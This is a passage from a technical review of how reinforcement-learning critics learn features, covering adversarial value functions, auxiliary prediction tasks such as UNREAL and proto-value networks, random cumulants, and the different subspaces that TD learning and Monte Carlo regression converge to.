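The policies behind the AVFs help explain the last result. Under these policies, the agent heads for the goal from cells with positive flow and gets stuck in corners or loops in cells with negative flow. Each AVF therefore separates cells by how they connect to the goal, and a thousand AVFs do so in many different ways. Without using a network, a singular value decomposition of the sets of value functions showed the same contrast between AVFs and random policies. The patterns were fairly stable for sets of 20 to 1,000 AVFs.

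The control test used the features as fixed inputs to a version of SARSA, a TD algorithm that learns action values for the agent's own policy. Bellemare and colleagues varied the number of features and averaged the return from the bottom left corner over 20 runs. Even many features trained on a single value function did not support a good policy. The feature matrix was not rank-deficient, so the features had independent directions, but the extra directions did not help reduce the error.

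AVF features performed much better, but only about as well as proto-value functions, an older kind of feature derived from the successor matrix of a random policy. Proto-value functions depend only on how the agent moves, not on the reward. The control test also left out the features from random deterministic policies. The test is therefore good evidence that one value function is too narrow a target, but much weaker evidence that the additional targets need to be adversarial.

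### Which policies and states should count

Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that most policies are uninteresting and might distract a learner. They answer that only AVFs affect the worst case, and that the policies behind AVFs have a purpose, but that purpose often includes avoiding reward. In the hall and the room, three of the four AVFs come from an agent that minimizes value in at least one state. One of them, (0, 2), is why the best feature is (1, 4) and not V*. An agent that learns to collect reward might never follow the policy behind (0, 2), and its critic would then predict the optimal policy's values less accurately for no benefit.

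The objective also gives every state the same weight. In the four rooms, an error in a corner that the agent never visits counts as much as one on the way to the goal. Bellemare and colleagues chose this partly for mathematical convenience, and suggest weighted errors as an alternative. Weighting states by how often the agent visits them would be closer to ordinary critic training, but those frequencies change with the policy. Squared error also gives more weight to large value functions. The AVFs (0, 1) and (0, 2) point in the same direction, but any single feature has four times as much error on the second as on the first.

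Considering only deterministic policies also requires the agent to see the true state. In the hidden-state problems that Anderson and Montúfar studied, a random policy can be extreme too, as in the two-button version of the pinched environment. A list of adversarial targets would then have to include random policies, and there could be infinitely many of them because the boundary can be curved.

The method as published does not scale. It stores a separate policy table for each AVF and uses the full matrix (I − γP)⁻¹, which is impossible for a video game. Bellemare and colleagues themselves call the algorithm "of limited practical relevance" in this form. They list three changes that a practical version would need:

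- The sampling should encourage diversity, because independent random interest functions are an inefficient way to find different AVFs.
- The agent should learn the AVFs alongside its main task. It would then be evaluating policies that it doesn't follow, which can make TD learning unstable.
- In large environments, the interest function should vary smoothly between similar states.

### The value-improvement path

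Dabney and colleagues suggest a smaller set of targets. They define a value-improvement path as a sequence of action-value functions that ends at the optimal one, in which the value of each state-action pair never decreases. Policy iteration produces such a path by repeatedly computing the current policy's exact values, then switching to the best action in every state. For a fixed γ, the length of its path grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, while the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

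In the hall-and-room example, policy iteration reaches V* = (1, 2) in one step from any other corner. Its path therefore contains two value functions, the starting one and V*, and the best single feature for them depends on the starting corner.

| Starting value function | Best single feature | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (1, 4) | 0.24 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.10 |
| (2/3, 4/3) | (1, 2) | 0 |

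Only an agent that starts at (0, 2) needs the feature that is best for all policies. An agent that starts at (2/3, 4/3) needs only V* as a feature, because its starting value function is proportional to V*. Dabney and colleagues argue more generally that the representation problem depends on where learning starts.

They also adapt an older theorem to action values. If the features can fit every function on the approximate path with an error of at most ε, then the distance between Q* and the action values of the agent's policies is eventually at most 2γε/(1 − γ)². Both the error and the distance are averages over particular distributions of states and actions. The factor in front of ε is 4 for γ = ½, but 19,800 for γ = 0.99, the discount factor in their experiments. The theorem supports the choice of target, but its bound is far too loose to explain an actual agent's scores.

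The future part of the path is unknown during training, so Dabney and colleagues used its past as a substitute. They added various auxiliary tasks to Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces its tendency to overestimate, and trained it for 200 million frames on each of 57 Atari games. Each task was a set of extra linear readouts from the last hidden layer:

- **Past policies:** the readouts predict the real reward that the agent's own recent policies would earn. Each of these policies comes from an earlier target network.
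- **Past mixtures:** the readouts all track the agent's current value function, but at different speeds, so the slower ones retain more of the past.
- **Cumulant policies:** a separate network learns policies that maximize invented rewards, and the readouts predict how much real reward those policies would earn.
- **Cumulant values:** the readouts predict the invented rewards themselves, under policies that maximize them.

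The two tasks based on the agent's past gave the best results overall. Dabney and colleagues report that learning the value-improvement path roughly doubled the baseline's mean and median scores. Scores were relative to human players, and each result was an average over three runs.

Dabney and colleagues also tested the features directly. They saved each network every 2 million frames and measured how well a linear readout of its features could fit the value functions of other saved networks, up to 30 million frames earlier or later. Agents whose features fitted future value functions well generally scored well later. The correlation between the error on future value functions and the future score was −0.995 for past policies, −0.895 for past mixtures and −0.518 for plain Double DQN. It was not statistically significant for the two cumulant tasks. They caution that these correlations do not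 establish a cause, because an agent that is doing well at a given time tends to have both better features and better future scores.

Past value functions may also be a poor substitute for future ones. In the earlier example, the agent that went from (0, 1) to (1, 2) immediately needed a new feature. The method relies on successive value functions in real tasks having more in common than that, and the Atari results suggest that they often do.

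The gains varied across agents and games. When Dabney and colleagues added past mixtures to Rainbow, a stronger agent that already predicts the whole distribution of returns, the mean score improved but the median did not change. Cumulant values did worse than the other auxiliary tasks on average, but did best on some games where exploration is especially hard. The researchers suspect that invented rewards are most useful when real ones are rare. Value functions that are nearly zero everywhere, as in the four rooms under random policies, contain little information for shaping features.

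This experiment did not test AVFs. Dabney and colleagues call them a principled way to choose policies that span the value polytope, but note that computing them exactly can be intractable. The closest substitute was cumulant policies, which would eventually cover all deterministic policies if the invented rewards were varied enough. Cumulant policies scored lower than the tasks based on past policies, which is expected if many of their targets are value functions that the agent never needs. However, they are only a loose substitute for AVFs because they are not selected for being extreme.

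### AVFs since 2019

AVFs seem to have had little direct use since Bellemare and colleagues introduced them. In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) describe earlier minimax approaches to representation learning, including AVFs, as "primarily theoretical". For their own work on Atari, they instead used the values of a random policy under many invented rewards, which avoids searching for a new policy for every target. The sampled value-prediction tasks in Echchahed and Castro's 2025 survey include random predictions, values at several time horizons and proto-value networks, but not AVFs.

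Alternatives that need less computation probably explain part of this. In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to predict randomly chosen features of its observations, conditional on random sequences of actions. These prediction tasks were competitive with carefully designed ones on Atari and in DeepMind Lab's 3D environments, and generating them did not require solving an NP-hard problem.

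## Auxiliary reward and value predictions

Adversarial value functions are expensive to compute, but other auxiliary tasks can also shape a critic's features. Each task has its own readout weights, and Echchahed and Castro write the combined training loss as

L = L_main + Σ λᵢLᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the error on task i and λᵢ sets how much that error counts. Agents generally don't use the extra predictions to choose actions. The predictions affect behavior only through the shared layers, which training adjusts to reduce all the errors at once.

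In many auxiliary tasks, the network predicts an immediate reward, the value of the true reward, or the value of an invented cumulant, which can be any signal that depends on the state. The table gives the target for each in the environment where the agent always moves from the hall to the room and stays there (γ = ½).

| Prediction | Target for a fixed policy | In the hall and the room |
|---|---|---|
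| Immediate reward | r | (0, 1) |
| Value of the true reward | (I − γP)⁻¹r | (1, 2) |
| Value of a cumulant g | (I − γP)⁻¹g | (1, 0) if g = (1, 0) |

The value of the true reward can also belong to another policy or use another discount factor, as in Dabney and colleagues' past-policy task.

Predicting immediate rewards and predicting values require different features. A reward predictor must distinguish rewarding states from all others, but it can represent states two steps and fifty steps from a reward identically. A value predictor must distinguish those two states, but it may not distinguish rewarding states from others. With γ = ½, a state that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode has the same value as a state that gives nothing and leads to a final reward of 2. A single feature equal to V cannot distinguish these states, but a reward predictor must. Predicting an invented cumulant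 can require distinctions unrelated to the reward.

### Reward prediction and value replay in UNREAL

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, combined all three kinds of prediction in an agent called UNREAL. It builds on A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of the agent in parallel. The actor and the critic share a stack of convolutional layers, which process the image, and an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. The training loss is

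L = L_A3C + λ_RP L_RP + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC L_PC,

where the last three terms stand for reward prediction, value replay and pixel control.

For reward prediction, the network receives three consecutive frames and classifies the next reward as positive, negative or zero. The loss L_RP is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Most steps bring no reward, so a network could get a low loss by always predicting zero. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore draw half of the reward predictor's training sequences from moments just before a nonzero reward. Sampling the critic's data this way would bias its value estimates, but it is acceptable for the reward predictor, which is used only to shape features.

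Reward prediction requires features that indicate, for example, that an apple is within reach. This task directly trains only the convolutional layers, because its readout bypasses the LSTM, so the critic's last-layer features change only indirectly.

Value replay repeats the critic's regression on stored experience. The agent keeps its latest 2,000 steps, picks a 20-step sequence at random, and fits the value of each state to the rewards that follow it in the sequence plus the discounted value prediction at the end. L_VR is the squared error of this fit. The main critic already requires features that separate states by expected return, so value replay adds more updates but no new kind of target.

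Pixel control uses invented cumulants. It divides the central part of the image into a grid of 20 × 20 cells and treats the average change in pixel brightness in each cell as a reward. For each of these 400 rewards, the network estimates the value of the policy that would maximize it. The network's features must therefore carry information about which parts of the image the agent can change, and how soon.

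On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D environment, A3C's mean score was 54% of an expert human's and UNREAL's was 87%. The median was 45% for A3C and 92% for UNREAL. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the mean more than doubled, but only the median did. UNREAL reached A3C's best score in about a tenth of the steps. These results come from the three best of 50 hyperparameter settings. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL's mean was 880% of the human score and its median 250%, though Zheng and colleagues describe its improvement there as marginal.

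Each auxiliary task improved the Labyrinth scores. This includes value replay, so a task can help without adding a new target.

### Features from regression on many values

Bellemare and colleagues proved which features result from regression on many targets at once. Let the targets be vectors ψ₁, …, ψ_T with one entry per state, and suppose the network can give every state any d features it likes. The features that minimize the total squared error then span the top d principal components of the targets. The proof has four steps:

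1. Only the column span of Φ matters, so describe it by d perpendicular vectors u₁, …, u_d of length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the best fit to a target ψ leaves a squared error of ‖ψ‖² − Σ(uᵢ·ψ)².
2. Add this up over all targets. The terms ‖ψ‖² don't depend on the features, so minimizing the error means maximizing Σ uᵢᵀMuᵢ, where M is the sum of the matrices ψψᵀ.
3. M is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, …, eₙ of length 1, with eigenvalues m₁ ≥ m₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Written in terms of these, the quantity to maximize is Σ cⱼmⱼ, where cⱼ is the squared length of the projection of eⱼ onto the span. Each cⱼ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to d.
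4. The sum is therefore largest when cⱼ = 1 for the d largest eigenvalues and 0 for the rest, which means that the span consists of the top d eigenvectors.

These eigenvectors are the principal components of the targets, computed without subtracting the mean. They are also the leading left singular vectors of the matrix Ψ whose columns are the targets. If the eigenvalues m_d and m_{d+1} are equal, several subspaces are equally good. If some states count more than others, the same result holds with a weighted definition of "perpendicular".

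For the hall and the room with a choice of actions, take the four corners of the value polytope as targets: (0, 2), (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2/3, 4/3). Then M has rows (1.44, 2.89) and (2.89, 10.78), and its eigenvalues are 11.60 and 0.62. The top eigenvector is proportional to (1, 3.5). A critic with this single feature has a total squared error of 0.62, which is the smaller eigenvalue. The minimax feature (1, 4) has a total squared error of 0.63, so the two criteria nearly agree here, though they need not in other cases. For example, repeating one corner many times in the list of targets would move the top eigenvector towards that corner but leave the minimax feature unchanged.

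The theorem also shows how an auxiliary task can harm the main prediction. Suppose the main target is (1, 2), the auxiliary target is (1, 0) with weight λ, and the critic has one feature. Then M has rows (1 + λ, 2) and (2, 4).

| Weight λ | Best single feature | Squared error on the main target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1.62) | 0.04 |
| 10 | (1, 0.27) | 2.81 |

With λ = 10, more than half of the main target's squared length of 5 lies outside the span of the features. The size of a target has a similar effect, since multiplying a cumulant by 10 multiplies its contribution to M by 100.

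With two features, this conflict disappears because the critic can represent both targets exactly. The theorem is then much less informative. If there are more features than independent targets, any feature span that contains the targets gives zero error, and regression does not determine the remaining directions. This is the case for a last layer with hundreds of units and a handful of tasks.

### One reward per state: proto-value functions

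Inventing cumulants lets a designer choose M. The simplest systematic choice is one task per state, with a cumulant of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The value function for each task is that state's column of the successor matrix, so all n tasks give the full matrix Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹. By the theorem, d features trained on these tasks span the same subspace as the top d left singular vectors of Ψ.

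If the policy picks its actions uniformly at random, these vectors are the proto-value functions that did about as well as AVFs in the four-room experiment. Mahadevan and Maggioni originally defined proto-value functions as eigenvectors of a matrix that records which states are neighbors. Bellemare and colleagues showed that the auxiliary tasks recover the same span, apart from a constant feature.

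A corridor of four cells shows what these features look like. The agent steps left or right with equal probability and stays in place when it hits an end wall. P is then symmetric, so its eigenvectors are also the singular vectors. With γ = 0.9, they are as follows.

| Singular value | Feature in the four cells, left to right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2.75 | 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 |
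| 1 | 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.61 | 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 |

The top feature is constant, the next one changes steadily from one end to the other, and the last one changes sign at every step. A critic with two features keeps the two smoothest. Suppose the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 per step. The random policy's value function is then (1.53, 1.87, 2.63, 3.97), and the two smoothest features fit it with a squared error of 0.28, compared with the function's squared length of 28.5.

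Someone who found proto-value functions in a critic could infer which cells are close together, but not where the reward is. In the example of the hall and the room, the top proto-value function is (1, 1), which is the same for both places. The single feature from AVFs is about (1, 3.5), and its higher value for the room reflects the reward there.

### Random cumulants and how many are needed

One task per state is impossible in a video game. Drawing T random reward functions, or cumulants, and predicting their values takes less computation. Let G be the matrix whose T columns are these cumulants, with independent entries from a standard normal distribution. The targets are Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹G. On average GGᵀ equals T times the identity matrix, so on average M is T times the matrix that the n indicator tasks would give. With enough random cumulants, regression should therefore find nearly the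 same subspace.

Le Lan and colleagues bounded the remaining difference. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of the successor matrix, and let p = T − d be the number of tasks beyond the number of features. The expected distance between the subspace from random cumulants and the top d left singular vectors is at most

√(d/(p − 1)) · σ_{d+1}/σ_d + (e√T/p) · √(Σ_{j>d} σⱼ²)/σ_d.

The distance is the sine of an angle. It is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if one of them contains a direction perpendicular to the other.

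The smaller the ratio σ_{d+1}/σ_d, the more clearly the environment separates the directions to keep from those to drop. In the corridor, the ratio is 0.36 for two features and 0.61 for three. With ten extra tasks, the bound is 0.57 for two features but 0.95 for three, which is almost no guarantee. However, a ratio near 1 is less serious than it looks, because confusing two directions with nearly equal singular values changes the subspace a lot but the prediction error only a little.

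For large T, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. In the corridor with two features, 100 extra tasks reduce it from 0.57 to 0.17. So many tasks are needed because they are chosen at random. The four indicator tasks would give the corridor's subspace exactly, and Le Lan and colleagues show that d tasks are enough if their cumulants are the top d right singular vectors of the successor matrix. But computing those vectors requires knowing how the environment behaves.

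The bound applies to Monte Carlo regression, and TD learning can learn a different subspace from the same cumulants. Le Lan and colleagues tested several kinds of cumulant in the four-rooms environment, with five features and 30 random seeds. For Monte Carlo regression, random 0-or-1 rewards recovered the singular vectors worst overall. One likely reason is that these rewards are never negative, so they all share a constant component that gets too much weight. With many tasks, orthogonal cumulants worked best.

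Lyle and Rowland argue for using the singular vectors as features because these vectors have the smallest expected error when the reward is unknown and every reward function of a given size is equally likely. To test how well four such features transfer between policies, they ran policy iteration in a small chain environment, computed the features for each policy, and measured the angle between the features' span and the value functions of the other policies. The singular vectors generally came closer to those value functions than random features did, though the angle grew with the distance between the policies.

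### Tests in larger environments

Like Dabney and colleagues, Lyle and Rowland expected invented rewards to be most useful when real ones are rare, because a critic that has seen no reward can fit its all-zero targets by shrinking its weights or features. They compared a Double DQN that used random cumulants with two versions that made extra predictions of the real return, and with an agent that predicts the distribution of returns. They tested the agents on five Atari games (Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q\*bert) and a harder version of Pong without negative rewards.

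The agent with random cumulants generally did well where rewards were sparse, with a particularly good learning curve on Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved on the games with frequent rewards, which Lyle and Rowland had not expected, but it was unstable on Seaquest. The evidence for sparse rewards comes from only two games. When the researchers removed rewards from three other games in a similar way, none of their agents learned to play them.

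Farebrother and colleagues learned features from random cumulants alone. Each cumulant gave a reward of 1 for every state in a large set, which a randomly initialized network defined. They used large sets because a reward for reaching one exact state is useless in Atari, where the same screen hardly ever appears twice. A second network, the proto-value network, learned from stored gameplay to predict the values of these rewards under a random policy. Linear readouts of its features then learned to play from the real reward.

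On several games, these linear agents played about as well as DQN after receiving only about 4 million rewards, a small fraction of what DQN receives. Apart from the scale of the features, their final stage can use only the column span. The result is therefore good evidence that invented value predictions can produce a useful subspace, even when the real reward has no influence on it.

The networks learned their best features with surprisingly few tasks, 10 or fewer for the smallest networks and 50 to 100 for the largest. Farebrother and colleagues note that Lyle and Rowland's agents also did best with a single auxiliary task on the few games they played. The bound for random cumulants improves with every extra task and does not account for a real network's limited capacity and shared weights, so it cannot explain why more tasks made the features worse. Farebrother and colleagues suspect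 that individual tasks yield richer features than the theory predicts. Part of the explanation may be that each task has a separate readout for every action, so ten tasks in a game with 18 actions already supply 180 targets.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their random action-conditional predictions without letting the main task shape the features. The targets are built from random functions of the observation, and the cumulant is the change in such a function's value from one step to the next. Some readouts predict the discounted sum of the cumulant. Others predict what would happen after a particular random sequence of actions, and these predictions are built up one step at a time. If the first action in the sequence is "left", for example, the target is the next step's prediction for the remaining actions.

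A 7 × 7 grid room illustrates why predictions are conditioned on actions. The cumulant is 1 whenever the agent bumps into a wall. Under a random policy, a cell near the top wall and its mirror image near the bottom wall have the same expected number of bumps, but their true values differ because the goal is in the top row. Predicting whether moving up would cause a bump distinguishes the two cells.

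In the stop-gradient version of the agent, the actor and critic learn from the shared features, but only the random predictions train the shared layers. These agents still outperformed an actor-critic that trained all its layers on the real reward, so the main task's gradient was not necessary for good features in this comparison.

### Better features or more gradients

None of these scores alone shows why an auxiliary task helps. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, distinguish two possibilities. The extra gradients might lead the network to the same features sooner, for example by reducing noise in the updates, or to different and possibly better features. Echchahed and Castro add that auxiliary tasks can reduce overfitting by acting as regularizers.

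Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal's experiment mostly supports the first possibility. They trained an actor-critic in VizDoom, a 3D game environment, and shortened the sequences of experience in each update from 128 steps to 8. The plain agent then failed to learn. Adding an auxiliary task that predicts the discounted sum of future images restored its performance in all three scenarios. Reconstructing the current image, which involves no prediction, did the same. Longer prediction horizons had no consistent advantage, although they did better than reconstruction in two scenarios.

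The auxiliary task did more than make up for a smaller batch. Shorter sequences also meant fewer samples per update, so the researchers ran a control in one scenario with 256 parallel agents instead of 16. This restored the batch size but not the performance. However, the experiment measured only scores, so it cannot show whether the agents helped by the auxiliary task had unusual features or merely escaped an early failure. Scores also depended heavily on the weight of the auxiliary loss, falling when it was too low or too high. The conflict in the one-feature example is one way a poorly chosen weight can lower scores.

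Jaderberg and colleagues compared auxiliary tasks on three Labyrinth levels, and their results are harder to explain by the number of gradients. Reconstructing the input provides an error signal for every pixel of every frame, but although it made early learning faster, it led to lower final scores than A3C without any auxiliary task. Predicting the next change in the pixels did better, and learning to control the changes did best, so the content of the targets evidently mattered. Jaderberg and colleagues suspect that reconstruction uses the network's capacity on irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects are rarely visible.

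Le Lan and colleagues also compared four kinds of cumulant, using each to pre-train features in the four rooms and in Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. All four made later online learning faster than it was without pre-training. The two best kinds were the singular vectors of the successor matrix and a learned clustering of states, both of which depend on how the environment moves from state to state. Plain random cumulants and random sets of states helped less, although they also supplied a gradient at every step.

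The experiments that most strongly separate the auxiliary task from the main task, those with proto-value networks and with Zheng and colleagues' stop-gradient agents, don't let the main task's gradient update the features. The auxiliary task therefore can't help by steadying those updates, and any benefit must come through the features it produces. These experiments show that auxiliary predictions can be enough to produce useful features, but not that the same mechanism explains the gains when both gradients update the features, as they do in UNREAL.

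A more recent paper, *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026), measures the features directly. It adds a readout that describes the agent's situation in a fixed text template: its position, goal, current subgoal, whether its last action helped, and what it is carrying. The simulator supplies most of these labels, including facts that the agent cannot see. The researchers trained agents on 60 grid-world tasks with sparse rewards, using 10 random seeds each, and examined the shared features at 40 points during training.

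The features' effective rank stayed high with the auxiliary readout and collapsed without it. With the readout, no unit became nearly inactive, and probes, which are small models trained to read a fact from the features, could more easily recover whether the target was in view and which subgoal the agent was pursuing. The content of the text also mattered. When agents described only their goal and subgoal, the target's visibility was no easier to recover than in the baseline. On one task where these agents were tested in detail, they earned a mean return of only about 0.1.

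These measurements show that the auxiliary task did more than produce the same features sooner within the training period. They don't show whether better features caused the higher scores. Nasir and colleagues point out that these measures of rank also rise when an agent learns to complete its task, and the agents with the extra readout completed more tasks. Comparing agents with equal scores, with and without the auxiliary task, would remove this problem. The result also doesn't apply directly to value prediction, because the target is a description of hidden facts, not the value of a cumulant.

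## Monte Carlo regression and temporal-difference learning find different features

The theorem about principal components applies when training fits the critic to finished values. Most agents instead learn auxiliary values by TD, so their targets contain the critic's own predictions. Le Lan and colleagues found that Monte Carlo regression and TD learning usually favor different column spans, even with the same policy, cumulants and number of features. Residual-gradient training can favor yet another.

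### Where training can stop

Let G be the matrix with one cumulant per column, S = (I − γP)⁻¹ the successor matrix, and W the matrix of readout weights, with one column per cumulant. The true values are SG and the predictions are ΦW. If every state counts equally, the TD errors form the matrix

E = G + γPΦW − ΦW.

TD changes W in proportion to ΦᵀE and Φ in proportion to EWᵀ, so it stops when both are zero. Three steps show which features allow this:

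1. Setting ΦᵀE = 0 gives W = BΦᵀG, where B is the inverse of Φᵀ(I − γP)Φ.
2. Setting EWᵀ = 0 gives GWᵀ = (I − γP)ΦWWᵀ. Multiplying by S turns this into SGWᵀ = ΦWWᵀ.
3. Substituting Wᵀ = GᵀΦBᵀ gives SGGᵀΦ = ΦC for some square matrix C. Every column of SGGᵀΦ is therefore a weighted sum of the features.

Thus SGGᵀ maps the features' span into itself, so the span is an invariant subspace of SGGᵀ. The same steps for Monte Carlo regression, with the error SG − ΦW, lead to the matrix SGGᵀSᵀ. The two conditions differ only in the extra factor Sᵀ, which makes the Monte Carlo matrix symmetric, so its eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of the targets SG. TD's matrix is generally not symmetric.

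With one indicator cumulant per state, G is the identity matrix and TD's matrix is S, which has the same invariant subspaces as P. There are usually many of these. Any d eigenvectors of P span one, so a critic could in principle stop with a poor choice. Le Lan and colleagues' main theorem rules out most of them. It assumes that:

- the policy is fixed, and training follows the exact average update in continuous time;
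- the features are tabular, meaning that each state's feature vector can move without affecting the others;
- the readout W has already reached its TD solution for the current features at every moment;
- G is the identity matrix, and every state counts equally;
- P has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, with a gap between the d-th largest eigenvalue and the next;
- Φᵀ(I − γP)Φ is invertible for every set of d linearly independent features.

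Under these conditions, an invariant subspace spanned by d eigenvectors is unstable unless those eigenvectors have the d largest eigenvalues. When it is unstable, a tiny disturbance grows and moves the features away from the subspace. To see why, suppose there is only one feature, an eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ, and we mix in a little of an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. The added component grows at a rate proportional to λᵢ − λⱼ, so it dies out only if λᵢ < λⱼ.

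### One feature for the hall and the room

Suppose the agent leaves the hall with probability ½ at each step and then stays in the room. With γ = ½, P has rows (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the successor matrix has rows (4/3, 2/3) and (0, 2). The values of the two indicator cumulants are the discounted numbers of visits to the hall and to the room. The critic must predict both values with one feature.

The top left singular vector of S is proportional to (1, 1.87), so Monte Carlo regression learns a feature whose value in the room is nearly twice its value in the hall. The eigenvectors of P are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, 0), with eigenvalue ½. TD learns the one with the larger eigenvalue, (1, 1), which doesn't distinguish the two states.

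To see how the training rules come apart, start both with the feature (1, 1).

- **TD:** the readout weights are (1, 1), so the critic predicts one visit to each place from either state. The bootstrapped targets are then 1½ and ½ in the hall, and ½ and 1½ in the room. In each state, one prediction is too low by ½ and the other too high by ½. The weights are equal, so the errors cancel and the feature stays where it is.
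- **Monte Carlo:** the best readout weights are (2/3, 4/3), the averages of the true values over the two states. In the hall, the prediction of hall visits is too low by 2/3 and that of room visits is too high by 2/3. The second error counts for more because its weight is larger, so the hall's feature falls. By the same reasoning, the room's feature rises.

When a TD critic predicts the same value for two states, the bootstrapped part of its targets is also the same in both. The true values would distinguish the states, but TD never uses them directly.

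In this example, we can trace how TD changes a single feature φ from start to finish. TD moves φ in proportion to Pφ − ρφ, where ρ = φᵀPφ/φᵀφ. If φ = (1, s), the slope s rises when it is between 0 and 1 and falls when it is above 1. A feature with a negative slope turns through the direction (0, 1) and then approaches (1, 1) from above. Every starting feature except (1, 0) and its multiples ends up aligned with (1, 1).

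The result extends beyond this environment. The rows of every transition matrix P sum to one, so the constant vector is always an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and no eigenvalue is larger. With identity cumulants, equal weighting and a single feature, TD's stable solution is therefore normally a constant.

Residual-gradient training uses the same errors as TD but without the stopped gradient, so it also adjusts the next state's prediction to reduce them. It therefore minimizes an ordinary loss, the total squared size of E. Le Lan and colleagues show that the best features for this loss span S times the top d left singular vectors of G. If G is the identity, all its singular values are equal, so any d directions are equally good.

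Weighting the states differently changes all three answers. The table compares equal weighting with training data in which the room appears four times as often as the hall.

| Training rule | Equal weighting | Room four times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo regression | (1, 1.87) | (1, 2.68) |
| TD learning | (1, 1) | (1, 2.50) |
| Residual gradient | any feature | (1, 3) |

TD's failure to distinguish the hall from the room therefore depends on weighting all states equally, and real agents rarely visit all states equally often. The stability theorem doesn't cover the right-hand column, but following the single feature directly, as above, confirms TD's entry in that column.

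### What remains unproved about convergence

Le Lan and colleagues write in their introduction that TD features converge to the top invariant subspace. Their theorem shows that the other candidate subspaces are unstable, but this does not prove that the features reach the top one. Elsewhere they more cautiously describe the theorem as a step towards proving that TD either converges there or diverges.

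The equations also imply that features close enough to the top subspace will converge to it. Because the readout always satisfies ΦᵀE = 0, the matrix ΦᵀΦ stays constant during training. The features can therefore turn, but they cannot grow without limit or line up with one another, so in this model they could diverge only by never settling.

The model is also idealized in that ΦᵀΦ stays constant, which fixes the singular values of Φ and hence its effective rank. The theorem therefore cannot explain why, in deep critics, rank falls under bootstrapping but not under Monte Carlo regression.

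The synthetic tests give some evidence of convergence, which the instability result alone does not prove. Le Lan and colleagues generated 30 random transition matrices for environments with 50 states and trained three features with each rule for 100,000 steps. They then measured the distance between the learned and predicted subspaces, from 0 for identical to 1 for perpendicular. Monte Carlo regression recovered the top left singular vectors, and TD recovered the top invariant subspace. For symmetric matrices, both rules found the same features.

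These runs used known transition matrices, identity cumulants and readouts solved at every step, so they test the mathematics but not whether it applies to neural networks. For the non-symmetric test, the researchers chose only matrices with real eigenvalues, to avoid convergence problems. This is a substantial restriction because large random transition matrices usually have complex eigenvalues too.

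The learned features depend as much on whether the readout adapts as on bootstrapping. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* analyzes TD with very many random cumulants and readouts fixed at their random initial weights. Each feature then becomes the value function of a random mixture of cumulants. Their span is random but leans towards the left singular vectors of S, as under Monte Carlo regression. Readouts that adapt fully to the features, as in Le Lan and colleagues' analysis, lead instead to the eigenvectors of P. A real critic is somewhere between these cases because its readout learns but is rarely fully adapted to the current features.

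### Features that never settle

A ring of three states illustrates the effect of complex eigenvalues. The agent always moves from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. The constant vector is again an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The vectors whose entries sum to zero form a plane, and P rotates every vector in this plane by 120 degrees.

If the critic has two features, one should be the top eigenvector, which is the constant vector. That leaves room for one direction in the plane. But P maps that direction to a different one, so the two features can't span an invariant subspace. The plane itself is a two-dimensional invariant subspace, but it doesn't contain the constant vector.

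Suppose one feature is constant and the other is a vector u in the plane. Bootstrapping pulls u towards Pu, which stays 120 degrees ahead of u as it turns. Solving the equations shows that u keeps its length and rotates at a constant speed proportional to γ/(1 + γ/2)², so the features never settle unless γ is zero. Le Lan and colleagues observed this rotation when they ran gradient descent on the ring.

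Monte Carlo regression has no preferred direction in the plane either, because the plane's two singular values are equal. But its targets don't move, and every choice of u gives the same loss, so training stops at whichever one it reaches. TD would also settle if there were one feature or three.

Le Lan and colleagues prove that if we draw the main reward at random and fit its readout by TD, the expected squared error is the same for every orientation of u. For a particular reward, the error depends on the orientation. With γ = ½ and a reward of 1 in state 1 only, the value function is (1.14, 0.29, 0.57), whose squared length is 1.71. As the features rotate, the squared error varies between 0, when their span contains the value function, and 0.43, when the span misses much of what distinguishes the states.

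Someone interpreting such a critic could find different subspaces in weights saved at different times, even though the policy and the cumulants had not changed.

### When the difference disappears

If P is symmetric, as it is for the randomly moving agent in the four-cell corridor, S is too. With identity cumulants, the Monte Carlo matrix is then S² and TD's matrix is S, so the two have the same eigenvectors. The eigenvalues of S are all positive, so squaring them doesn't change their order, and both methods favor the same features. Le Lan and colleagues prove this for any cumulants with GGᵀ = I, provided that all states count equally.

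Useful policies seldom have a symmetric P, because an agent that walks towards a goal rarely walks back. This asymmetry makes the top singular vectors differ from the top eigenvectors.

The difference also disappears if there is only one reward. Le Lan and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their lemma about invariant subspaces. Let G be a single column r. Then SG is the value function V, and the two matrices are

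- Vrᵀ for TD;
- VVᵀ for Monte Carlo regression.

Both have rank one and turn any vector into a multiple of V, so any span that contains V is a possible stopping point under either rule. Learning can also stop at degenerate points, where all readout weights are zero and no feature can change. This happens if every feature is perpendicular to r under TD, or to V under Monte Carlo regression. With one feature, these points are unstable, so the feature normally moves towards V.

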